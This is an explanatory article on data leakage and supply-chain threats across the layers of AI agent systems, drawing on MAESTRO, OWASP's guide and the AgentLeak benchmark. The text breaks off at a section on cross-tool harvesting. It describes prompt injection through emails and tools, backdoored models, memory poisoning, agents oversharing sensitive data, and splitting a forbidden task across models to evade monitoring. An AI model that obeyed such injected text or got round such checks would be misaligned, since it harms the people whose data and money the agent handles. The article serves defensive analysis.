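# Data leakage and supply-chain compromise across the layers of AI agent systems

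## What an agent stack is and how it is divided into layers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. It can search a database, send a message or make a payment, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. An agent needs many parts besides the model, and different companies usually make and run them. The model and these parts form the agent stack, which includes the outside services that the agent calls. This arrangement creates two security problems. The first is inter-layer data leakage, in which sensitive data from one part of the stack escapes through another, as when a customer's bank details turn up in a log file. The second is supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker can reach the system through a component that its operator obtained from someone else, such as a free software library.

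Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list the usual parts of an agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agent takes a loosely specified goal, makes a plan and acts on it without continuous human intervention. The agencies point out that each component widens the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in.

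### An agent that handles expense claims

A company might use an agent to process its staff's expense claims. When an employee emails a hotel receipt, the agent reads the email and looks up the company's travel policy in a document store. It then sends the claim and the relevant policy passages to a language model through a gateway library, which provides a common way to call models from different providers. The agent runs in a cloud container, which packages a program with the files it needs. The container also holds the credentials the agent uses to log in to other systems. As it works, the agent sends traces (step-by-step records of what it read, the model's output and which tools it called) to an outside monitoring vendor. If the claim is in order, the agent approves the payment and emails the employee.

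The example is invented, but the agencies describe a similar case, a procurement agent with access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and paying out money based on an email is arguably not one of those.

An agent framework, such as LangChain or CrewAI, is a library that connects the model to memory, tools and control logic. A language model produces only text, so to approve a payment it writes a structured request, which the framework carries out. A tool is an operation that the model can request in this way. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, a tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the inputs it accepts. The model chooses among tools largely based on this information.

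Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the protocol. According to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, the server may run on the same machine as the agent or on a remote one, where it typically serves many clients at once. The AI application fetches a list of tools from each server it connects to and merges them into a single registry for the model. Text written by a stranger can therefore reach the model before any tool is called. The specification requires client software to distrust a tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

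A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when needed. The folder is built around a file named SKILL.md. Anthropic devised the format and, as it notes in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), later published it as an open standard. The Agent Skills documentation describes three stages of loading. At start-up the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions, and it may then run the scripts in the folder. A reviewer therefore has to check both the text that the model follows and the code that the computer executes.

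The credentials in the container probably include access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents to another system to show that it has permission to use it. Anyone who holds a token of the common "bearer" type gets the access it grants. The six agencies warn that attackers can steal tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

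Attackers can also misuse an agent's permissions without theft, through prompt injection. They place text in material the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Prompt injection is difficult to prevent because a language model does not inherently separate instructions from data, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Researchers have tried to detect injection attempts, to train models to prioritise real instructions, and to mark which text is data. The centre regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. It prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone else can trick into using its authority on their behalf.

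Security engineers pay particular attention to trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between people, organizations or components with different levels of trust. An employee's email crosses one when the agent reads it, and the agent's traces cross another on their way to the monitoring vendor.

### Threat models and STRIDE

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and how. For example, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, defines each threat by four elements: the actor who starts it, the surface they act on, the capability they have and the goal they pursue.

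Long before agents, engineers built threat models by checking a system against six kinds of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed this list at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from a security firm. The initials give the name STRIDE:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else;
- tampering with data or code;
- repudiation, which means denying an action one has taken;
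- information disclosure;
- denial of service, or making a system unavailable;
- elevation of privilege, which means gaining rights one should not have.

Bishop Fox argues that STRIDE analysis breaks down for agents. It normally begins by sorting a system's parts into processes, data stores, data flows and actors, but an agent can be all four. An agent may also be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially hostile outsider for another.

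Ken Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, makes a different complaint, that STRIDE lacks the scope for AI-specific threats such as poisoned training data and does not explicitly consider interactions between agents. The claim about scope seems overstated, since an analyst could file poisoned data under tampering, and Huang grants that STRIDE is a good starting point. But nothing in STRIDE's six categories would lead an engineer new to machine learning to look at the training data.

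### The seven layers of MAESTRO

Huang, who co-chairs the AI safety working groups of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) on the alliance's website on 6 February 2025. MAESTRO sorts threats mainly by where they occur in a system, rather than by what goes wrong, as STRIDE does. It lists threats for each layer of a seven-layer reference architecture that Huang had already described, in which each layer groups parts with a similar function. It also includes a shorter list of threats that span layers and a procedure for using the framework.

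Layer 1, foundation models, contains the language model. One threat to this layer is a backdoor, which makes the model behave in a particular way when a hidden trigger appears in its input. Layer 2, data operations, covers the systems that store and prepare an agent's data. A typical component is a vector database, which represents passages of text as lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. An attacker might tamper with data in this layer so that the agent acts on false information.

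The agent framework and similar toolkits belong to Huang's layer 3, agent frameworks. Huang lists supply-chain attacks among this layer's threats, in which an attacker compromises a library the framework depends on before the developer receives it. Huang's layer 4, deployment and infrastructure, sits below the framework and runs it. This layer includes containers, and one threat to it is a container image with malicious code inside.

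Layer 5, evaluation and observability, consists of the tools people use to test and monitor agents, such as logging systems and dashboards. One threat Huang lists for this layer is data leakage through observability, where a misconfiguration exposes sensitive information in logs or dashboards.

Huang draws layer 6, security and compliance, as a vertical layer that cuts across all the others, since access rules and legal requirements apply everywhere in the stack. A typical component is a system for managing identities and permissions. However, Huang assumes that AI agents also serve as security tools, and all seven threats listed for the layer concern these agents, so the list covers little about ordinary problems with passwords and permissions. In one of the threats, an attacker designs activity so that a security agent fails to detect it.

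Layer 7, the agent ecosystem, is where agents interact with users, business applications and other agents. One of its components is a public registry of agents. This layer has the longest list of threats, with thirteen. One is tool misuse, in which someone manipulates an agent into using its tools in unintended ways.

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a community known for its lists of common software flaws, adopted the framework within three months. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), dated 23 April, uses MAESTRO's layers to apply the organisation's existing taxonomy of agent threats to systems of several agents. MAESTRO's *Overview*, the opening page of a separate playbook based on the guide, describes the layers as a complement to the taxonomy rather than a replacement. The taxonomy lists fifteen numbered threats, and the layers give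 analysts an order in which to search for these and others. The guide lists further threats, numbered 16 to 47.

The guide works through three cases, which MAESTRO's *Case Studies* summarises: an agent that reimburses expenses, a set of agents that trade on blockchains, and MCP itself. All three are plausible scenarios rather than actual incidents. The first resembles the expense-claims agent above, with document retrieval, tools and a human reviewer.

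Four months later, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identified seventeen classes of threat that the guide had missed, ten entirely and seven in part. Most arise from how agents behave towards one another, for instance when a planning agent overrides the objections of an agent whose job is to check its work. In one that directly concerns supply chains, attackers could use AI-generated messages to manipulate or blackmail open-source maintainers. These are mostly gaps in the lists of threats, and filling them doesn't require changing the layers.

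It is less clear how many teams use any of this. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes security teams whose developers run agents in production without threat models for them. The evidence comes from conversations, so it doesn't show how common this is.

On 22 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance opened *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for peer review, expanding the original seven layers to ten. The companion architecture in the alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) groups the ten layers into three domains: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3); agency, environment and execution (layers 4 to 7); and governance and accountability (layers 8 to 10). *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) matched the parts of a web-browsing agent to the original seven layers, and *Beyond the Mandate* still relied on them in August 2026.

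### The expense-claims agent in seven layers

The parts of the expense-claims agent fit into the original seven layers as follows.

| Layer | Parts of the expense-claims agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model |
| 2. Data operations | The document store with the expenses policy |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The agent framework, the gateway library, and the definitions of the payment and email tools |
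| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud container and the credentials inside it |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The traces and the vendor's monitoring service |
| 6. Security and compliance (vertical) | The permissions that fix what the agent may read, approve and send |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The staff who submit claims, the email service and the payment system |

Several of these placements are judgement calls. The gateway library connects to the model, and the MAESTRO playbook counts a model's programming interface as part of layer 1. But the gateway is also a third-party library, and Huang places libraries and their dependencies in layer 3. The credentials are stored in the container, while the systems that issue and manage them belong to layer 6. The playbook's glossary assigns accounts that use such credentials to both the container's layer and layer 6. The monitoring vendor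 is an outside company, like much of layer 7, but its function puts it in layer 5. The playbook lists email services under infrastructure, but in this system the mailbox is mainly where outsiders send the agent material, which is a reason to put it in layer 7.

Published analyses differ in the same way. The playbook lists tool definitions under layer 3. *Beyond the Mandate* classifies threats by the object the attacker changes, so it puts a threat that alters an MCP tool's description under layer 7. Two careful analysts can therefore put the same fault in different layers, and anyone who claims that a threat crosses layers needs to say which layer model they are using.

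## What makes a threat cross-layer

A threat is cross-layer if its path from fault to harm runs through two or more layers. The path starts with a fault, such as a malicious change to a library or a mistaken output from the model. The effect then passes along a route of components and ends in a harm, such as a stolen credential or a wrong payment. If the fault, route and harm all lie in one layer, the threat belongs to that layer.

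Suppose an attacker slips malicious code into the gateway library of the expense-claims agent. In MAESTRO's original seven layers, the fault is in layer 3. The code copies the credentials in the container (layer 4), and the attacker uses them to take money through the payment system (layer 7). A threat is also cross-layer if the fault and the harm are in the same layer but the route between them passes through another. For example, a false entry in the document store (layer 2) might lead the agent to delete a correct entry from the same store, by a route that runs through the agent framework (layer 3).

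The definition is broad, since nearly any model fault that does harm outside the conversation has to pass through the framework and a tool. An engineer therefore learns little about how serious or unusual a threat is from knowing that it is cross-layer. The threat's path is more informative, because a check could be added at each step.

### MAESTRO's five kinds

Huang illustrates cross-layer threats with an attacker who exploits a weakness in the container infrastructure (layer 4) to reach a running agent. The attacker then puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2), and this data poisons the next update of the model (layer 1). Huang lists five kinds of cross-layer threat:

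- supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises a component in one layer, such as a library, to affect other layers;
- lateral movement, in which an attacker with access to one layer uses it to compromise another;
- privilege escalation, in which an agent or attacker gains unauthorised rights in one layer and uses them to reach others;
- data leakage, in which sensitive data from one layer becomes exposed through another;
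- goal misalignment cascades, in which one agent's goals go wrong, for instance because of poisoned data, and the error spreads to other agents.

These kinds overlap because they describe different parts of a threat's path. A supply-chain attack is a way in, while lateral movement and privilege escalation happen after entry. Data leakage, the subject of the AgentLeak benchmark, is an outcome. A goal misalignment cascade is both a way of spreading and an outcome. The gateway library attack described above starts as a supply-chain attack and becomes lateral movement when the code reaches the container's credentials. The compromise of LiteLLM, a real gateway library, also fits more than one kind, so an analyst who counts threats by kind will count some of them twice.

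Three of the five also appear in Huang's lists for single layers. Supply-chain attacks on a framework's dependencies are in layer 3, lateral movement within the infrastructure is in layer 4, and data leakage through logs and dashboards is in layer 5. So you can't tell from a threat's name whether it crosses layers. A dashboard leak stays in layer 5 if it exposes test scores that the monitoring system produced, but it crosses layers if it exposes bank details from the document store, because the leak began in layer 2.

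### An invented expenses rule

*Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, a chapter of the MAESTRO playbook, works through a case from OWASP's guide in detail. The agent is much like the expense-claims agent described earlier, and a human reviewer checks a sample of its decisions. The company's real policy requires receipts for all expenses over $25. The case then runs as follows:

1. While reasoning about a claim, the model states a rule that does not exist: expenses under $1,000 need no receipt and get automatic approval. It even supplies a section number. Researchers call a false output of this kind a hallucination.
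2. The agent saves the rule in its working memory, which feeds into the document store. The store has no record of which passages came from official documents and which came from the model.
3. An employee submits a $950 claim without a receipt. The agent searches the store for the receipt requirements and finds the invented rule, because its wording is close to the query.
4. The agent concludes that the claim complies with policy, calls the approval tool and triggers the payment. No person sees the decision first, since the claim is below the threshold for human approval.

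The chapter assigns the case to layers 1, 2 and 3. The harm arguably also reaches layer 7, if the payment system belongs there. The chapter also describes what a reviewer would find by examining each layer alone.

| Layer reviewed alone | What the reviewer would find | What the reviewer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model sometimes hallucinates, so its output needs validation | A hallucinated rule can enter the document store |
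| 2. Data operations | Outsiders might poison the documents, so the store needs protection | The company's own model can add false content |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The agent calls the approval tool correctly | A correct call can rest on a false rule |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | A person checks a sample of decisions | The reasons for a decision may cite a policy that does not exist |

According to the chapter, no single-layer analysis would have found the complete chain, but that depends on how narrowly each reviewer works. A careful reviewer of the document store would ask which programs can write to it and find that the agent can. The broader argument that parts can pass separate reviews and still combine into an unsafe system needs better support than a hypothetical case.

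The case shows that a cross-layer threat needs no attacker. The employee may be honest, and the only fault is the model's mistake. The chapter points out that a model might give the correct policy 99 times and the invented one once, which makes the fault hard to find by testing. It also attributes the problem to the agent's autonomy, arguing that a person who had to approve every claim would catch the invented policy the first time it was used. This seems optimistic, because the same chapter lists another cross-layer pattern in which human reviewers can't keep up with an agent's output and begin to approve it without really checking.

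MAESTRO's *Case Studies* gives a slightly different version, in which the search returns content that only appears to support the invented rule. In the first version, labelling everything the model wrote would let the agent tell the invented rule from official policy. That may not help here, because the content could be genuine policy text and the store may contain nothing false to label. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a review of security frameworks, describes controls from OWASP's ranked list of ten agent risks that would suit the first version. They include checking all content before it enters memory, recording its source, and giving more trusted sources more weight in retrieval.

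### Threats that are easy to confuse with cross-layer ones

An attack can have many steps and still stay in one layer. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the software that manages containers, move from one machine to the next, and use the machines to mine cryptocurrency. These steps all happen in MAESTRO's layer 4.

Each step of an attack may also be harmless on its own. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey that divides agent security by levels of autonomy, describes attacks on chains of actions, which exploit how operations combine. It treats the whole chain as a problem of its execution level. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that an agent may have permission for each of several operations but not for what they achieve together. Such combinations can arise within one layer or across several.

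The same type of fault can also occur in several layers with no path between them. Huang lists denial of service separately under layers 2, 3, 4 and 5, because an attacker could overload the data stores, the framework, the infrastructure or the evaluation system. These are four single-layer threats, unless the failure of one system brings down another.

Layer 6, security and compliance, cuts across all the other layers, so almost any incident touches it and could be called cross-layer. A sensible rule is to count layer 6 as a step in the path only when one of its own controls fails or does damage. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give an example that OWASP's guide leaves out. A security filter cleans up a query on its way to a database and removes some of its context, so the database may return sensitive data. The fault is in a layer 6 control, and the leaked data is in layer 2.

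Each agent has parts in several layers, but a failure can spread between agents while staying within one layer. In a marketplace of agents, one dishonest agent might deceive a second, which passes the false information to a third. In MAESTRO, all of this can take place in layer 7. The expense case involves three layers but only one agent. A goal misalignment cascade that starts with poisoned data involves several layers and several agents.

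A failure can spread between agents that don't communicate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems whose agents share memory, databases or permissions, where one compromised agent can repeatedly trigger harmful actions elsewhere even though nobody programmed the agents to coordinate. It is therefore worth recording which agents a failure reaches as well as which layers it crosses.

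Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt found a related gap in OWASP's guide, which they say treats hallucinations as isolated events. In their example, an agent that carries out tasks invents a software function, and the agent that checks its work accepts the function because of prior trust. The criticism is fair for hallucinations that spread between agents, but the guide's expense case does trace a hallucination within a single agent through to a payment.

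### Redrawing the layers

Suppose the document store fails to read a record and writes an error message containing an employee's bank details to a log. In MAESTRO, the data has passed from layer 2 to layer 5, so this is a cross-layer leak. TrendAI's *The Road to Agentic AI*, from the security company Trend Micro, divides an agent system into data, orchestration, agent and system layers. Its data layer holds the models, memory and logs, so the same leak stays within one layer, although the bank details are just as exposed.

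The scheme of Wong and Saade has a similar effect on some supply-chain threats. It appeared in R Street's *The Rise of AI Agents* (2025), a study from an American think tank, and has four layers that follow the agent's work:

- perception, which takes in data;
- reasoning, which interprets the data and chooses what to do;
- action, which carries out the choice through tools and outside services;
- memory, which keeps information for later tasks.

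Wong and Saade discuss flaws in machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, along with insecure systems for hosting models, under the reasoning layer. If an attacker uses a flawed library to tamper with a model, the threat crosses from layer 3 to layer 1 in MAESTRO, but the flaw and the harm are in the same layer in Wong and Saade's scheme. The expense case crosses layers in both schemes, and in Wong and Saade's it runs from reasoning to memory to action.

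Two readers of the same scheme may also disagree about where a threat belongs. R Street places prompt injection in the action layer, while Lazer and colleagues, summarising Wong and Saade's model, place it in reasoning. If an email tricks the model into misusing a tool, the attack could remain within the action layer under R Street's placement, but it crosses from reasoning into action under Lazer and colleagues' placement.

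Each scheme makes some paths easier to see. MAESTRO has separate layers for infrastructure, monitoring and the outside ecosystem, which helps an analyst looking for leaks into logs. The four functions suit errors that build up as an agent works, like the invented rule. They suit supply chains less well, because R Street discusses outside models under perception, software libraries under reasoning, and third-party services under action. TrendAI handles this spread by marking external components in a separate colour, whichever layer they are in.

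TrendAI also provides an exposure matrix of what an attacker needs for each attack to succeed. An outsider may be able to carry out the attack directly, or may first need control of a particular component, any component in a given layer, or another layer. This is more useful than a "cross-layer" label alone because defenders can see what an attacker must compromise first.

Whether a threat crosses layers therefore depends partly on how the layers are drawn. This still matters in practice when the layers match how an organisation divides its security work. If one team looks after the document store and another the logs, neither may be responsible for preventing a leak from the store to the logs.

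*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) places two parts of the attack surface in different layers only if they have independent trust boundaries and need different defences. This rule, meant to make the division less arbitrary, produces seven layers: foundation, cognitive, memory, tool execution, multi-agent coordination, ecosystem and governance. The foundation and cognitive layers share the same neural network, but Chu separates them because tampering with a model's trained weights is a different problem from misleading its reasoning while it runs.

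Chu's layers fit the expense case well. The cognitive layer relies on its own reasoning, and the memory layer accepts whatever it retrieves, so the invented rule passes through both before it reaches tool execution. But the rule for separating layers is hard to apply to ordinary language, because the same malicious sentence can appear in a tool's response, the agent's memory and the model's current context, and one filter might catch it in all three.

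### Trust boundaries instead of layers

An analyst could look for trust boundaries instead of layers. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) lists several in agent systems, including the points where outside content enters the model's context, where an agent calls a tool, and where a developer takes a component from a public registry. Google's guidance on agent security singles out the point where an agent passes its inputs to its reasoning core. These inputs mix the user's commands with material from other sources, and the agent has to tell the two apart.

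This approach handles the bank details well. If an outside vendor runs the logging service, the details leave the company when they enter the log, however the analyst groups the parts. The approach also avoids some false alarms. Data that moves between a framework and its container crosses from layer 3 to layer 4 in MAESTRO, but if the same people control both with the same permissions, there may be no trust boundary to protect.

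The expense case is harder. One company may run the model, the document store and the framework, all with the same permissions. A trust boundary exists between the model and the store only if someone decides that the model's statements deserve less trust than the official policy. The list in *Agents of Chaos* would prompt an analyst to consider that decision, because it includes the points where an agent uses retrieved text and where memory enters a new session. But the developers never made the decision, so a diagram of the boundaries they had in mind would have shown nothing wrong.

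Trust boundaries also depend on judgement, but they are better than layers for deciding where to put a check, because the judgement is about who can change something and who relies on it. Layers are still useful as a checklist, so that an analyst remembers to look at the logs as well as the model. A good record of a threat would first name the components and trust boundaries on its path, then add the layers as labels.

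### Classifying by mechanism or by several dimensions

*LLM agents security duality* (2026) classifies threats by source rather than by layer. Endogenous threats come from flaws in the agent, exogenous threats from outside adversaries, and interaction threats from feedback between the agent and its surroundings. Under this scheme, the invented rule starts as an endogenous threat, but an engineer cannot tell from the source alone where the damage will appear.

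Truong-Le and colleagues classify by causal mechanism in a systematic review. From 98 sources they extracted 284 distinct attacks, and they assigned each to one of eight classes according to its decisive mechanism. The classes are:

- prompt injection and action hijacking;
- attacks on tools, MCP and the action layer;
- poisoning of memory and retrieval;
- attacks that depend on several agents;
- backdoors and other triggered compromises;
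- attacks on computer-use and coding agents;
- attacks through skills and the supply chain;
- manipulation of goals, tasks and planning.

Under this method, two attacks that arrive in the same skill can count separately. One may work because the model follows the skill's written instructions, and the other because the computer runs the skill's script. A defender needs different checks for each, and a layer label could hide that difference. The classes aren't fully separate from layers, however, because several are still named after components such as tools and memory.

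The review records where an attack enters and what activates it in separate fields. In its model, an attacker inserts material, the agent encounters and interprets it, the attack activates and possibly spreads, and detection and recovery follow. Insertion and activation can happen at different times and in different components. Recording them separately captures most of what "cross-layer" is meant to convey, without requiring agreement on the layers. But the review covers only malicious attacks, not ordinary hallucinations, so it excludes the expense case.

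Baek and colleagues, whose survey covers 66 studies, describe each threat along four dimensions at once:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the set of affected surfaces, such as memory or tools. B is the set of boundaries through which the compromise enters or spreads, and P is the set of security properties it violates. A is the set of agent architectures in which researchers have tested the threat, such as a single agent or a hierarchy of agents. Each set can have several members, so a threat can span more than one layer. For example, if an attack arrives through a tool, misleads the agent's reasoning and ends in an unauthorised action, it receives a label for each of these.

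The notation deliberately leaves out order and causation, which seriously limits its use for tracing a path. A malicious tool response might corrupt an agent's memory, or a corrupted memory might lead the agent to misuse a tool. Both threats affect memory and tools, so they could get the same labels, but they need checks in different places. The lifecycle in *Agents of Chaos* is better for tracing a path because it keeps the stages in sequence.

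The earlier work on gaps still adds to both surveys. Several of the threats that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt found missing or only partly covered in OWASP's guide involve no attacker. In one, a task changes slightly each time one agent hands it to another, until the last agent does something nobody asked for. A classification restricted to malicious attacks would leave this out. In another, an attacker splits a forbidden task among several agents so that each part looks acceptable. The example pairs a model that refuses unsafe requests but writes ordinary code with a second model that has had its safeguards removed. Monitoring either model alone would not detect the harmful result.

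## Data leakage between layers

Sensitive data leaks when it moves between layers, or out of the stack, in a way that the rules for that data do not allow. The definition depends on these rules because agents have to move data to do their work. To reimburse an employee, for example, an expense-claims agent must pass their bank details to the payment system. If the same details appear in a monitoring trace, they have leaked, unless the company has decided that its monitoring vendor may have them.

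El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, take a similar view. They start from contextual integrity, a theory in which a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of its context. They also separate three situations that people often lump together as "leakage":

- **Exposure inside the system.** An agent that checks receipts also receives the employee's bank details. Some exposure is necessary, since an agent can't use data it never sees.
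- **Transfer across a trust boundary.** The bank details reach the monitoring vendor in a trace, although the rules don't allow it.
- **Actual harm.** Someone reads the trace and uses the details for fraud.

Data can be exposed without being transferred, and transferred without causing harm. A laboratory test can count exposures and show that a transfer is possible, but only an investigation of a real incident can establish harm.

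### Routes through the stack

Data can leak through messages between agents, because an agent that delegates part of a task often sends all the information it has about the task. In a healthcare workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent gave the user an appointment confirmation that leaked no data, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. The four frameworks they tested, LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGPT and MetaGPT, had no built-in way to filter such messages.

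Shared memory keeps data after a task ends. If an expense-claims agent saves one employee's bank details there, a later search might retrieve them while the agent is handling a colleague's claim.

Tool arguments are the inputs that the model writes when it calls a tool. If the tool runs on someone else's server, these inputs leave the company. El Yagoubi and colleagues built an investment-advice application with deliberate flaws, including an instruction to check a client's bank account number with a calculator tool. They ran it once with each of five models, and four put client data into tool inputs. Tools can also bring in more data than the model needs, such as a whole customer record in response to a question about one field.

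Logs and traces record the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so they can contain data that the agent decided not to send. Deleting the logs is rarely an option, because investigators need them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety and privacy, recommends keeping tamper-evident traces for audits and removing personal information from logs where required. These aims conflict to some extent, since an investigator may need to know exactly which bank details the agent read.

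Stored files, such as reports and exported spreadsheets, remain after the task ends and often have their own access permissions. A monthly summary in a shared folder may be open to people who cannot query the original database. An attacker with a stolen connector token can read the data directly.

### How AgentLeak measures leakage

AgentLeak is a benchmark with 1,000 scenarios divided equally among healthcare, finance, legal and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a "vault" of sensitive fields, such as a patient's name, diagnosis and social security number. Two domain experts rated how necessary each field was for the task, and a field entered the allowed set only if both considered it at least probably required. The median vault has 29 fields, of which the task needs three.

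El Yagoubi and colleagues define a leakage event as follows:

∃ vᵢ ∈ (V \ A), ∃ Cⱼ ∈ C : sim(vᵢ, content(Cⱼ)) > τ

V is the vault, A is the allowed set, and V \ A is every field the task does not need. C is the set of channels through which data can flow. The function sim measures how closely a channel's content matches a field, and τ, set at 0.72, is the threshold for a match. A leak occurs if at least one unnecessary field appears in at least one channel, directly or in a close enough paraphrase.

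The formula has a single allowed set, but the accompanying rules let the set vary by channel. For instance, a scheduling agent may need to tell another agent the patient's name but have no reason to write it in a log. A more exact formula would give each channel its own set, Aⱼ.

There are seven channels:

| Channel | Content | How thoroughly it was tested |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Final outputs to the user | All runs |
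| C2 | Messages between agents | All runs |
| C3 | Tool inputs | Sample of 100 scenarios per model |
| C4 | Tool outputs | Demonstration only |
| C5 | Shared memory | All runs |
| C6 | System logs | Sample of 100 scenarios per model |
| C7 | Stored files | Demonstration only |

Five models attempted every scenario, which left 4,979 runs after 21 failures. Each run included a single-agent version and a two-agent version with a coordinator and a worker. Half of the scenarios had no attacker, and the rest included attacks such as malicious documents and compromised tools.

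The detector first looks for planted markers, then for known formats such as credit card numbers. Finally, a language model judges whether the text discloses a field by paraphrasing it. In a separate test, the detector wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages and missed about 7% of leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because the detector misses some leaks, but false alarms raise the measured rates. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks confirmed 94.

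### Leak rates in messages, memory and outputs

With two agents, sensitive data leaked in the final output in 27.2% of runs, in messages between agents in 68.8%, and in shared memory in 46.7%. At least one of these channels leaked in 68.9% of runs, so checking only the messages would have identified nearly every run that leaked.

In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs that El Yagoubi and colleagues studied (41.7%), the final output was clean but a message or the memory was not. Data leaked somewhere in 68.9% of runs and in the output in 27.2%, so an audit of the output alone would have missed about 60% of the leaking runs. They report that such audits miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs.

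Messages leaked more often than outputs for every model:

| Model | Final output | Messages between agents | Clean output but internal leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

All of these models date from 2024, although the tests ran from October 2025 to January 2026. Newer models may leak less, so the rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current agents. The large gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large also suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal, even though El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute most of the leakage to the architecture.

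The rates also depend heavily on the test. In a separate trial of the four frameworks without attackers, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases. In the main experiment, they leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks, so ordinary cooperation between agents exposed about as much data as attacks did. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests to the attacks in the main experiment, but the rate was just as high without them, so something else in the set-up must have doubled it.

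El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that adding an agent raises total exposure by a factor of 1.6, but they compare one channel in the single-agent runs with three in the two-agent runs. The final output leaked more often with one agent (43.2% of runs) than with two (27.2%). The comparison of totals needs care because a single agent, though it has no other agent to write to, can still leak through tools, logs and long-term memory.

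In the smaller samples, unnecessary data appeared in tool inputs in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and in logs even more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 74% of scenarios through tool inputs and 85% through logs, even though its final outputs leaked the least in the main experiment.

Filters on the final output did not reduce leakage through internal channels. In one set of tests without attackers, a filter cut leaks in the output from 48% to 1%, while the internal rate stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that masks unnecessary fields in messages and memory. Across 120 scenarios, it cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Under stricter settings that stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, they completed only 35% to 65% of tasks in a set of 50 scenarios.

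### Does sharing inside one system count as leakage?

One could object that these internal "leaks" disclose nothing to anyone, since the same company may run both agents with the same permissions. Few people would call it a leak when one part of an ordinary program passes a customer record to another. El Yagoubi and colleagues partly agree. They say their benchmark mainly measures breaches of policy, not confidentiality, and that a company that fully trusts its agents and secures its logs may reasonably accept the extra sharing.

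El Yagoubi and colleagues reply by appealing to data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use and share only the data a task requires, even internally. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and Quebec's privacy law both include this principle, and American health privacy law has a similar "minimum necessary" standard. On a strict reading, a company could break these rules by oversharing between its own agents, although El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the legal status of messages between agents is unsettled. They also argue on practical grounds that every extra copy of the data can end up in a log, outlast its purpose or fall into the hands of an attacker who compromises one agent.

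The practical argument is stronger because it applies whatever the law says. It supports calling the extra copies a risk, but it doesn't show that a leak has occurred. If two agents share an operator, permissions and logs, a message between them that carries too much data is better described as exposure. It becomes leakage if the receiving agent has different permissions or belongs to another company, or if the company's own rules restrict the data to particular tasks.

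It is also unclear what the 68.8% covers. One definition in *AgentLeak* treats all vault data in internal channels as unauthorised, whereas the formula exempts the fields that a task needs. If the measurements used the stricter definition, the figure includes some disclosures that the tasks required.

### Cross-tool harvesting

A malicious tool can obtain internal data by requesting it from the agent. In cross-tool harvesting, a tool collects data that the agent received from, or intended for, another tool. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Les Dissonances*, studied this attack in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks with large public collections of tools.

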